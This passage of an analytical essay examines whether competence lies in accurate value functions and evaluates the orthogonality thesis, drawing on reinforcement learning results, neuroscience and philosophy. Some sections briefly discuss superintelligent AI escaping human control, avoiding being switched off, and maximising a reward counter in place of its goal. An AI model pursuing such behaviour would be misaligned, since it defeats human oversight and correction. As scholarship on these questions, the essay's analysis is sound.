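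In the earlier choice between two paths, going left brings 1 and going right brings 0 and then 5. Suppose that the right-hand path goes through a corridor, that the agent's estimates for the path and the corridor both start at 0, and that α is 0.5. On the first trip, the agent receives nothing on entering the corridor, and its estimate for the corridor is still 0, so its estimate for the path stays at 0. It then receives the 5, and its estimate for the corridor rises to 2.5. On the second trip, when it enters the corridor, its estimate for the path rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.5) = 1.125, which is already more than the 1 it would get by going left. After many more trips, the estimates settle at 5 for the corridor and 4.5 for the path.

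In his 2015 slides, Sutton describes this as learning "a guess from a guess". It is a little surprising that it works, but Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that one version, Q-learning, finds the optimal values of all actions without a model of the environment, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and stores its estimates in a table.

### What errors cost

The proof doesn't help much with the real world, which is far too big for a table. An agent there has to use an approximation such as a neural network, and its estimates will always be somewhat wrong. Singh and Yee, in a 1994 note, worried that small errors might lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, and showed that they can't. If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, acting greedily loses at most

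2γε/(1−γ)

At worst, the agent overrates the situation it moves to by ε and underrates the one it should have moved to by ε, so it can choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best one. It could repeat a mistake of that size at every step, and the discounted losses would then add up to 2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the bound. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.18 per mistake and 1.8 in total. With γ at 0.99, the bound on the total rises to 19.8, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards needs much better estimates to get the same guarantee.

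*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the same bound but describes it as probably loose. In Sutton's example with A and B, suppose the agent has the right value for A but underestimates B by 5, an error of 3%. Leaving A now looks worth 130.16 and staying looks worth 130.39, so the agent stays in A forever. It collects 10 at every step, for a return of 100 instead of 133.77. The 3% error therefore loses the agent a quarter of its possible return, although this loss of 33.77 is well below the 90 that the bound allows.

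Large errors can also be harmless. In the earlier version of the two-path example, where the agent updated directly from its returns, it began going right once its estimate for that path reached 1.26, still 3.24 below the truth. From then on it did as well as an agent with perfect forecasts. The estimates only need to put the available actions in the right order. Gerald Tesauro, who built the backgammon program TD-Gammon, reported in a 1995 article that the program's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, far larger than the usual difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. The program still chose well because the positions it was comparing resembled each other, so its errors about them mostly cancelled out.

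So the component claim is false if "accurate" means numerically close. We can repair it by saying that competence depends on ranking options correctly, and that mistakes matter more when the options differ a lot in value. This seems to be what most defenders of the claim would want.

Values are always defined for a particular policy, which further complicates this view. Sutton illustrates this with an agent that has to walk along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, falling off gives -100, and one step in ten is random because the agent is still exploring. Q-learning learns the values of the best route for an agent that never slips. This route runs along the edge, so the agent keeps falling off. Sarsa, a related method, learns the values of what the agent actually does, including its random steps. It takes a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward while learning, even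 though Q-learning has better estimates of the optimal values.

### Backgammon, Go and chess

TD-Gammon is still the best example supporting the view. It began as a neural network with random weights that estimated the chance of winning from a backgammon position. The program played itself repeatedly, adjusting each estimate towards the next one. Sutton says that six weeks of this made it the best player in the world. It chose moves with only a shallow search, so almost all its skill lay in its value estimates.

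In 2015, DeepMind's program for Atari video games used a network that received the pixels on the screen and predicted the final score for each of 18 joystick actions. The program usually took the action with the highest prediction. It had no world model and did not search. The same learning algorithm, without tuning for particular games, reached human level on more than half of 49 games.

Go is a harder test of this view because researchers can measure how much search contributes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). When AlphaGo Zero plays, it uses the rules of Go to look ahead along the moves its policy favours, uses its value estimates to judge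 the positions it reaches, and picks the move that comes out best.

With this search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. Without the search, playing whichever move its policy rated highest, the network had a rating of 3,055. That is still professional standard, roughly level with the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. But the loss of 2,130 points is larger than the gap between a decent club player and a world champion in chess.

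Switching off AlphaGo Zero's search also switched off its value estimates, which it uses only when it looks ahead, so the experiment doesn't quite show that search matters more than value. It does show that the policy alone was far from perfect, even after 40 days of training. An agent with perfect value estimates would have needed to look only one move ahead. AlphaGo Zero had to make up for imperfect estimates by looking at a great many positions, which it could do because the rules of Go gave it a world model with no errors.

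AlphaZero, its successor, gives some idea of how far better judgement can make up for less search. In the 2018 paper describing it, DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Its better sense of which moves and positions were promising more than made up for Stockfish's thousandfold advantage in speed.

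Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, came closest to testing the component claim in its pure form. They trained a large network on positions from 10 million games to predict the winning chances that Stockfish assigned to each legal move. The network then played the move with the highest prediction, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. So good value estimates alone can give an agent most of the competence it needs, at least in chess.

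Stockfish had used search to produce the estimates the network learned from, so in a sense the network still relied on search. Although it could beat almost anyone, the network also had trouble finishing games it had already won, which is the maze problem again. When several moves all led to certain victory, their estimated values were nearly the same, and the network could shuffle its pieces without ever delivering checkmate. The researchers had to use Stockfish to help in such positions.

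### Language models without a value function

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, seems to be highly competent without ever having learned a value function, which would be odd if competence were the accuracy of one. Until then, developers who trained language models by reinforcement learning had mostly used PPO, which trains a second network, often as big as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. DeepSeek trained R1 without this second network.

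In its place, DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers to the same question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and gets 4 of them right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like it. A wrong answer scores about −0.6 and becomes less likely. With this method, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

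This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim about "all efficient methods". Silver and Sutton had already complained, in a 2025 passage that *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes, that training on human feedback side-stepped value functions by replacing them with human experts. The complaint is somewhat imprecise, because PPO, then the standard method for that training, does learn a value function. It fits DeepSeek's method better, although DeepSeek mostly scored outputs against an answer key instead of relying on human experts.

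Fox and Loewenstein (2025) think that policy-gradient methods, the family DeepSeek's method belongs to, still depend on value. They were writing about psychology, where critics of the idea that brains store the values of actions often propose policy-gradient models as an alternative. These models adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turns out well. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a model can act without stored values but needs some measure of value to learn, because its updates depend on how well things turned out. DeepSeek's group average is an example. It estimates the current policy's expected reward on a given question, which is a value in the textbook sense, even if the trainer then discards it.

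I think this reply is correct but doesn't fully support the component claim, which was that the accuracy of a value function inside the agent explains the agent's competence. DeepSeek's estimate is a rough average over a handful of attempts, and the finished model acts without it, so the skill is in the policy. Sutton himself told students in the 2015 tutorial that a learned value function is "optional" in policy-gradient methods, where it makes learning less noisy. He added that in many problems the policy is simpler than the value function. For example, a person can know to carry an umbrella under dark clouds without any idea how much better off it will make them.

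DeepSeek's method gives up the ability to tell the good parts of an answer from the bad. If a model takes ten thousand words to reach a correct solution and spends three thousand of them on a dead end, the dead end gets as much credit as the rest. A value function could in principle detect when the reasoning went wrong. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they had also tried guiding the model with a search like AlphaGo's, but struggled to train a value model good enough for it.

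Others have had more success with value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2024) that the value networks in ordinary PPO were barely better than chance at picking the most promising of several next steps in a mathematical argument. They instead estimated values by having the model finish the argument several times from each point, and the results improved. In *VAPO* (2025), Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance returned to a learned value function but trained it much more carefully. Their model, built on a 32-billion-parameter base model, scored about 60 on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's method had scored 47 with the same base model, and the best previous method without a value function had scored 50.

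In *VAPO*, ordinary PPO with a badly trained value function scored only 5, and the full method scored only 11 without the step that trains the value function before the policy. Using a good value function worked better than using none, but using a bad one worked much worse. This is decent evidence that the quality of value estimates matters a great deal while an agent is learning. It also explains why DeepSeek could do so well without a value function.

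### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Sutton also cites evidence from the brain. Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys behave like the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. These neurons fire when a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, they go quiet at the moment it was due. If brains learn values in a similar way, a person with damage to the parts that use those values should still know a lot but choose badly.

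Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a person like this in 1985, an accountant they called EVR. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain, along with much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region above and behind the eyes. He still did very well on intelligence tests. But he started a business with an unsuitable partner and went bankrupt, lost several jobs, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, going over each restaurant's menu and seating plan and driving past to see how busy it was.

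Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a gambling task in 1994 to study this problem in the laboratory. A player draws cards from four decks. Every card from two of the decks wins $100, but these decks also contain large losses, so ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two decks pay only $50 a card, but their losses are smaller, so ten cards gain $250 overall. Healthy players start with the high-paying decks and gradually move to the profitable ones. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the decks that lost money.

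A 1997 follow-up seemed to separate knowledge from choice entirely. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and could say so, but still drew from them, while three of the ten healthy players chose well without ever working it out. The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and the patients did not. This looks very much like a working world model attached to a faulty value system.

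The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because there were so few patients. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that most of them knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing them, so it is doubtful that their bodies reacted to the difference before they knew about it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to learn to prefer those decks and then unlearn that preference. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

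This suggests that the patients can estimate values and act on them, but are slow to revise an estimate when things change. That is a narrower fault than insensitivity to future consequences, though it is still a fault in the value system. A person with it might well keep putting money into a failing venture. But it doesn't explain the three patients who knew the decks were bad, and it doesn't obviously explain the evenings EVR spent unable to choose a restaurant, when nothing had changed.

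Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described a case of this kind in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He recalled reading about a man who no longer felt emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thought emotions might do for people what a value function does for a machine, letting them judge how things are going long before the final result. He was also hopeful about value functions for language models, and when Patel mentioned DeepSeek's difficulties with them, he attributed those difficulties to a lack of faith in deep learning.

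Yet Sutskever did not think competence consists in having a good value function. He told Patel that anything an agent can do with one it can also do without one, only more slowly. Slowness may be tolerable for a language model that can attempt a problem thousands of times, but for a person with one career and one set of savings it can amount to failure. This may be why the damage is so disabling in EVR and why the lack of a value function is so easy to overlook in DeepSeek-R1.

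### Trading one part for another

An agent's parts can, to a large extent, substitute for one another. An agent with perfect values needs to look only one step ahead, while one with a perfect world model and unlimited time needs no value function, because it can follow every line of play to the end, as a computer easily does at noughts and crosses. A policy can store the results of either method. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) notes that planning is most useful when an agent's policy or values are poor but its model is accurate, and Go fits that description very well. The share of an agent's competence that comes from its value function therefore varies. In TD-Gammon it was nearly all of it, since the program's shallow search could add little to the choice of moves, whereas in DeepSeek-R1 it is hard to identify any contribution from a value function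 after training.

The component claim is more plausible as a claim about learning. All the successful learners described here improved by comparing what happened with some estimate of what to expect, and the results from ByteDance suggest that agents learn better when their estimates are better. As a claim about what a competent agent has in its head, it is too strong, though it is probably closest to the truth for agents that, like most animals, have to act over long periods, get few second chances and cannot simulate the consequences.

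Even there, the view omits an important part of competence: how an agent copes when the world changes. Suppose the office robot has learned that the corridor by the kitchen is a good place to be when its battery is low, because the charger is at the end of it. Then someone moves the charger upstairs. The robot's estimates are now wrong for the corridor, the kitchen and everywhere else it used to pass on the way, and with temporal-difference learning alone it will have to correct them trip by trip. A robot with a good world model needs to update only the charger's location, and can then work out new values for the whole building before it sets off.

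## The view that goals and capability are independent

The office robot's world model would be just as useful if its owner changed the robot's goal. If the owner rewards it for wallets instead of cans, it still knows the layout of the office, the hours people keep and where they hang their coats. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis think something like this is true of minds in general, so an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals.

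### Hume on reason and desire

The argument goes back to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the idea that reason and passion compete to control a person. He thought reason only works out what is true and what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, but he acts on the answer only because he wants to pay it. Learning that one thing causes another would not move him if he cared about neither. Hume concluded that reason can direct desires but cannot create them, and he called it "the slave of the passions".

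Hume also argued that a desire, or passion, cannot be mistaken because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. In this respect he compared it to being thirsty or over five feet tall. He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on something that doesn't exist, or when they choose means that won't work, but he held that the fault then lies in a false belief. For example, someone may long for a fruit they believe to be delicious, and stop longing for it when they learn that it isn't. Where no false belief is involved, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

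If Hume is right, an excellent reasoner could have almost any goal, though that doesn't mean reasoners' goals are random. Hume believed that people have instincts, such as benevolence and kindness to children, which work so calmly that people mistake them for reason. Clever people may often seem to reason their way to decent conclusions because they had decent desires to begin with. A machine without those desires could reason just as well and reach different conclusions about what to do.

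### Bostrom's thesis

Many philosophers reject Hume's account and think that believing an act is wrong can be enough to motivate someone not to do it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore tried to state a thesis that would hold even if Hume were wrong. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

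Bostrom first tries to weaken the intuition that a very intelligent machine would want sensible things. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the bawdy comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably want food and safety, since it would have evolved, but a machine need not want either. These comparisons are a good reason to distrust generalisations from people, but they can't show that any particular combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

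Bostrom then supposes that some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An intelligent agent might still have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might never acquire those beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires. He also discusses a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and says only that the man could be very good at planning.

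### Possible, easy or likely

People have used the thesis to support claims of different strength. The *possibility claim* is that highly capable agents with almost any final goal could exist. The *ease claim* is that people could build a capable agent with one goal about as easily as with any other. The *no-tendency claim* is that training an agent to be capable does not push it towards particular goals.

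Bostrom argues only for the possibility claim. He warns in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He rejects the ease claim, since he expects a machine that counts sand to be easier to build than one with human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this is already a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a comforting one.

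The essay mainly criticises people who defend the possibility claim and then talk as if they had established the no-tendency claim. Its author asked readers what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These polls are tiny, and the change of wording clearly mattered, but they suggest that the name "orthogonality thesis" causes confusion. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

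Even if an agent of any capability could have any goal, it doesn't follow that capable agents have no tendency towards particular goals. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives an example from evolution, where a species that strives for its own extinction is possible but natural selection is unlikely to produce one. To find out which goals an agent is likely to have, we need to know something about how it came to have them.

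Some defenders state the thesis more carefully. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes it to mean that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals, which is compatible with a strong tendency towards some goals. Tarsney also studies agents with randomly generated goals, but uses the randomness to represent ignorance about an agent, not to predict what developers will build.

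### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave the thesis its fullest defence in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He begins with scientists, who are intelligent but don't share a common morality. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski sent bombs through the post. These cases show that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in people, but it would take a representative sample to show that the two are uncorrelated.

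Armstrong then turns to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but in theory it does extremely well with any reward signal it is given. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong had said that AIXI could maximise any utility function, meaning any ranking of outcomes expressed in numbers. A reader objected that AIXI can maximise only a signal it receives, not a state of the outside world, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. The correction matters because an agent that maximises the reading on a paperclip counter does not have paperclips themselves as its goal, and a broken counter stuck on a high number would meet its goal just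 as well.

To get from AIXI to agents that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like designer to build a smaller agent that would pursue a given goal in our world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have that goal must say that this designer would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years and every incentive to succeed, and that neither reward training nor evolution could produce such an agent.

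Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he admits that most of them follow from denying that such an agent can exist. The list therefore mainly restates that denial to show how strong it is, rather than giving separate reasons to reject it. The most persuasive item is the claim that even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal. This is hard to believe of most goals, because people will work on almost anything for enough money or under a serious enough threat.

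Armstrong argues that if we could build an agent of roughly human ability, we could probably build one with any goal that a human has ever had. A digital copy of a person's brain would presumably share that person's goals, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. The draft extends the range further with the example of employees, who accept a very wide variety of goals to get paid, including walking dogs and bombing villages. A designer could combine a capable planner that wants payment with a simple program that pays it for pursuing the designer's goal, and the whole system would then pursue that goal. This supports the possibility claim well, and it gives the ease claim some support as long as a simple program can measure whether the system is achieving the goal.

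In the draft, Armstrong also considers whether agents might all come to share a small set of goals as they became superintelligent. He argues that their designers would try to prevent this. A designer with immoral aims, for example, would use every available trick to stop the agent from caring about morality, and the agent would come to care only if all those tricks failed. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He thinks it more plausible that a few goals would turn out to be unreachable, which would still count against a strict reading of the thesis.

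Armstrong, the thesis's most thorough defender, rejected the no-tendency claim. He did not think he had proved the thesis for agents that people could build. In the published paper, he argues for a weaker conclusion about those agents, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals. In the draft, he adds that the range of likely goals will narrow as researchers learn how AI works, and that by the eve of the first real AI the thesis "will likely have pretty much collapsed" as a guide to what to expect.

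Developers have since built very capable systems, and there is now evidence about the goals that training tends to produce. For instance, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that current language models understand morality well enough to make extreme misreadings of their goals unlikely. That argument may be wrong, but the claim that goals and capability can vary independently gives no reason to reject it.

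### Replacing what a planner maximises

The replacement argument is the most direct argument for independence. If we change only the quantity that a capable planner maximises, its knowledge and planning ability remain. Armstrong says that the thesis would be trivially true of an agent built around an explicit utility function, since we could swap in another one.

The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining aliens who offer people huge sums to make paperclips. The people would learn metallurgy and raise capital, and they would be no less intelligent for it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should answer them just as well. The forum calls this the strong form of the thesis. An older version of the page said that creating a capable agent with an odd goal would be no harder than achieving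 the goal itself. The current version makes this claim about the agent's existence instead of its creation. That is better supported, because the example suggests that paperclip makers could be efficient but doesn't show how to make a machine want paperclips.

The successor representation, a method that Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced, makes the replacement argument exact. An agent that uses it stores how much it expects to visit each place and counts later visits for less. If the agent takes action a, and Sₜ is where it is after t steps, its visit weight for a place x is

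M(a, x) = P(S₁ = x) + γP(S₂ = x) + γ²P(S₃ = x) + …

where P is the probability of being there at that step. If R(x) is the reward for arriving at x, the value of the action is

Q(a) = M(a, x₁)R(x₁) + M(a, x₂)R(x₂) + …

with one term for each place. As Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain, this splits value into how often the agent will be somewhere and how rewarding it is to be there.

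In the choice between two paths, going left takes the agent straight to the left end, and going right takes it through a corridor to the right end. With γ at 0.9, the weights are

| | Left end | Corridor | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the original rewards of 1, 0 and 5 at these places, going left is again worth 1 × 1 = 1 and going right is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If someone swaps the rewards at the two ends, going left is worth 1 × 5 = 5 and going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent now goes left, and it only had to learn the new rewards because the numbers in the table haven't changed.

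An agent that stored only the values 1 and 4.5 could not do this. The 4.5 might come from a reward of 5 with a weight of 0.9 or a reward of 9 with a weight of 0.5, and the agent could not tell which. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that a value function mixes knowledge of the world with a goal, so the agent has to relearn its values when the goal changes. The successor representation stores the two separately. The agent can learn the weights by temporal-difference learning, with a 1 for each arrival at a place instead of a reward.

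### Old goals in the visit weights

In the two-path example, the agent makes only one choice, so the weights depend only on the layout. In longer problems, the weights also depend on the agent's policy, which usually depends on its earlier rewards.

Suppose the corridor ends at a staircase, with one room upstairs and one downstairs. The rewards are 1 at the left end, 5 upstairs and 0 downstairs. The agent learns to go right and then upstairs, so for going right it stores a weight of 0.9 for the room upstairs and 0 for the room downstairs. Then someone changes the reward upstairs to 0 and the reward downstairs to 10. Using its old weights, the agent calculates that going right is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0. It therefore goes left and gets 1, although going right and then downstairs is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

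The building hasn't changed, and the agent may know where the stairs lead. But its weights record where it used to go, which was upstairs, because the reward was there. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the general point that the best policy changes with the reward, and that the successor representation alone can't supply the new policy. Carvalho and colleagues expect the recalculated values to be a good first guess in most cases, but here they are a very bad one.

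The agent could avoid the mistake by using a world model to plan again from the start, comparing all the routes and finding the one worth 9. This is the replacement argument in its pure form, and it works for any reward the agent can compute, if the model is accurate and the agent has time to search. The agent could instead store separate weights for several policies and act on whichever gives the highest value under the new rewards. If it had also stored the weights for going downstairs, it would go right. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to open a fridge and to open a drawer. When it needs milk, it can work out that it should use the policy for opening the fridge.

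Most capable agents have limited time and rely on shortcuts they learned while pursuing particular goals. Suppose, for example, that AlphaGo Zero's designers had changed its goal after training from winning at Go to capturing as many stones as possible. It would still have had the rules and its search method. But its policy would still have favoured moves that help to win, and its value estimates would have tracked who was winning, which is a poor guide to how many stones it will capture. It would have lost much of its skill until it trained again.

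Changing the goal *before* training is much easier, which better supports the ease claim. DeepMind's Atari program was trained on 49 games this way, with uneven results. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. So some goals are harder to train for than others, even with the same method, but the difficulty depends more on how often the program receives reward than on whether the goal is good or bad.

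Researchers have also built agents that can be given a new goal after training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes behavioural foundation models, which train on recorded sequences of events without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent produces a policy for it without further learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one kind of agent did about 80% as well on a set of unseen simulated control tasks as the best methods did after full training on each task.

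This shows the replacement argument working, at least in simulations. But *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method only "pseudo reward-free", because the agent practises on a range of sampled tasks during training. Its flexibility comes partly from having already pursued many goals. Some versions also describe the world by a limited set of features. According to *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), these versions are guaranteed to produce an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. An agent whose features leave out colour would have trouble if it were rewarded for collecting red things.

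*Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an argument by Beren Millidge, objects mainly that a system able to serve any goal equally well has to give up shortcuts that would help it with the goals it meets most often. Goals and intelligence can therefore be separated to different degrees, and most designs will fall short of complete separation. This seems right, and the missing 20% is roughly what one would expect if it is. The argument weakens the ease claim when someone wants to change the goal of a finished agent, but it doesn't affect the possibility claim.

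### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If intelligence means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, it may seem obvious that intelligence can be combined with any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which rejects this thesis, observes that classical decision theory assumes from the start that knowledge and preferences are independent. Armstrong concedes that some philosophers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defends it because people argue surprisingly often that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally.

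In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think the definition causes a problem for the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They argue that the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends, while the claim about control needs general intelligence. If these are different, the two premises can't be combined. Müller and Cannon still accept that an instrumentally intelligent machine could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

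This objection overstates what Bostrom's definition settles. We can define a good cook without mentioning honesty, but whether any good cooks are dishonest is still a question of fact. Similarly, Bostrom's definition means that a bad goal doesn't count against an agent's intelligence, but it doesn't tell us whether an agent could have that goal and also predict people, do science and make plans that work. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* mentions the possibility that an agent can't model social behaviour well without some genuine sense of social responsibility. If so, the thesis would be false of any agent that needs to understand people, even on Bostrom's definition.

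This also limits one of Bostrom's own defences. He says that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an intelligent agent might lack the ability to understand them. This defence works only if the agent can do without that ability. A pebble collector that persuades people to help it needs to know what they consider right, but that is a fact about people, which it can use without agreeing with them. Neither Bostrom's definition nor the replacement argument settles the harder question of whether it could understand people's moral reasons as well as they do and remain indifferent.

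For the same reason, Müller and Cannon's distinction doesn't make instrumental intelligence safe. Skill at finding means to an end, across enough situations, already includes persuasion, engineering and avoiding being switched off. An agent with these skills could be very hard to control, even if it never asked whether its goal was worth pursuing.

### Goals that need intelligence or refer to it

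Some combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible. A thermostat can't aim at a just society, because it has no way to represent one. Bostrom accepts that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motives. Armstrong avoids the problem by limiting his claim to highly intelligent agents and excluding goals too complex even for them. His examples are a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and one that would take the agent twenty years to check each time. He still includes goals that are impossible to achieve, since an agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic, just as people have tried to square the circle.

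Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start out highly intelligent, but it won't stay that way for long. An agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient has the same problem indirectly. A more mathematical example uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Suppose an agent wants to prove the statement that would be unprovable for it if it were more intelligent. Each gain in intelligence changes which statement that is, so the agent's intelligence can't vary while its goal stays the same.

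Sometimes an agent's environment limits which goals it can have. If people switch off every machine whose goal is to make paperclips, a paperclip maximiser will not last there, though it might do well elsewhere. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore separates two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in *every* environment, while in the weak version each combination is possible in at least *some* environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version. Bostrom gives a milder case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it enough to trade.

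These exceptions barely weaken the possibility claim, because they rule out very few of the goals that anyone worries about. Emptying a pensioner's bank account, for example, is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence. If anything, the limit on complexity is a greater problem for good goals, since human welfare is much harder to specify than the digits of pi. This is why Bostrom thought a machine with human values would be harder to build than one with a simple goal. Language models have made part of that difficulty look smaller, because they can already represent human values in great detail. But a model can represent a value without having it as a goal, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's motives without sharing them.

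## The view that values and intelligence develop together

Learning a lot about the world often changes what people want. Someone who stops believing in God, for example, may no longer want to be a priest. Critics of the orthogonality thesis think minds generally work like this. They think that describing a planner as having a replaceable goal leaves out how planners become good at planning.

Arguments for this view support conclusions of very different strength. One is that an agent's values may influence its competence, as when a birdwatcher hears calls that other walkers miss. Another is that growing competence may change an agent's values. A third is that growing competence may improve those values, giving the agent morally better aims. Only the third would link intelligence with good values, because an agent whose values shaped its skills, and whose skills then changed its values, could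 still become steadily crueller.

### Beliefs and goals in limited minds

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She places this view between two extremes, which can be drawn as a right angle if intelligence and goals are independent, and as a diagonal line if all agents come to share one set of goals as they grow more intelligent. She guesses that the real line is about three degrees off the diagonal, but isn't sure what that number would measure. She argues mainly against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as stated on the online reference site Arbital, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal faces no special difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

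Her argument starts from the limits of computation. In textbook decision theory, an agent has a probability for every possible state of the world and a utility for every outcome. Evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Real agents can't do these calculations in a complicated world, so they have to rely on rough and partly inconsistent judgements about what is true and what is worth having.

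Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time they swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can keep selling them swaps until their pennies run out. If they notice, they have a good reason to give up one of the three preferences, but they can't work out which one by logic alone. Thinking harder changes what they want, and two people who start with the same preferences may end up with different ones.

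Taylor's more technical model is logical induction, a method she and four colleagues published in 2016 for estimating how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted it. Computer programs bet on statements in a market, a theorem prover settles the bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so nothing forces their prices to a particular level, but the prices keep changing as the programs find connections with other statements. Taylor suspects that values are similar in that reflection keeps revising them but doesn't lead to a single answer.

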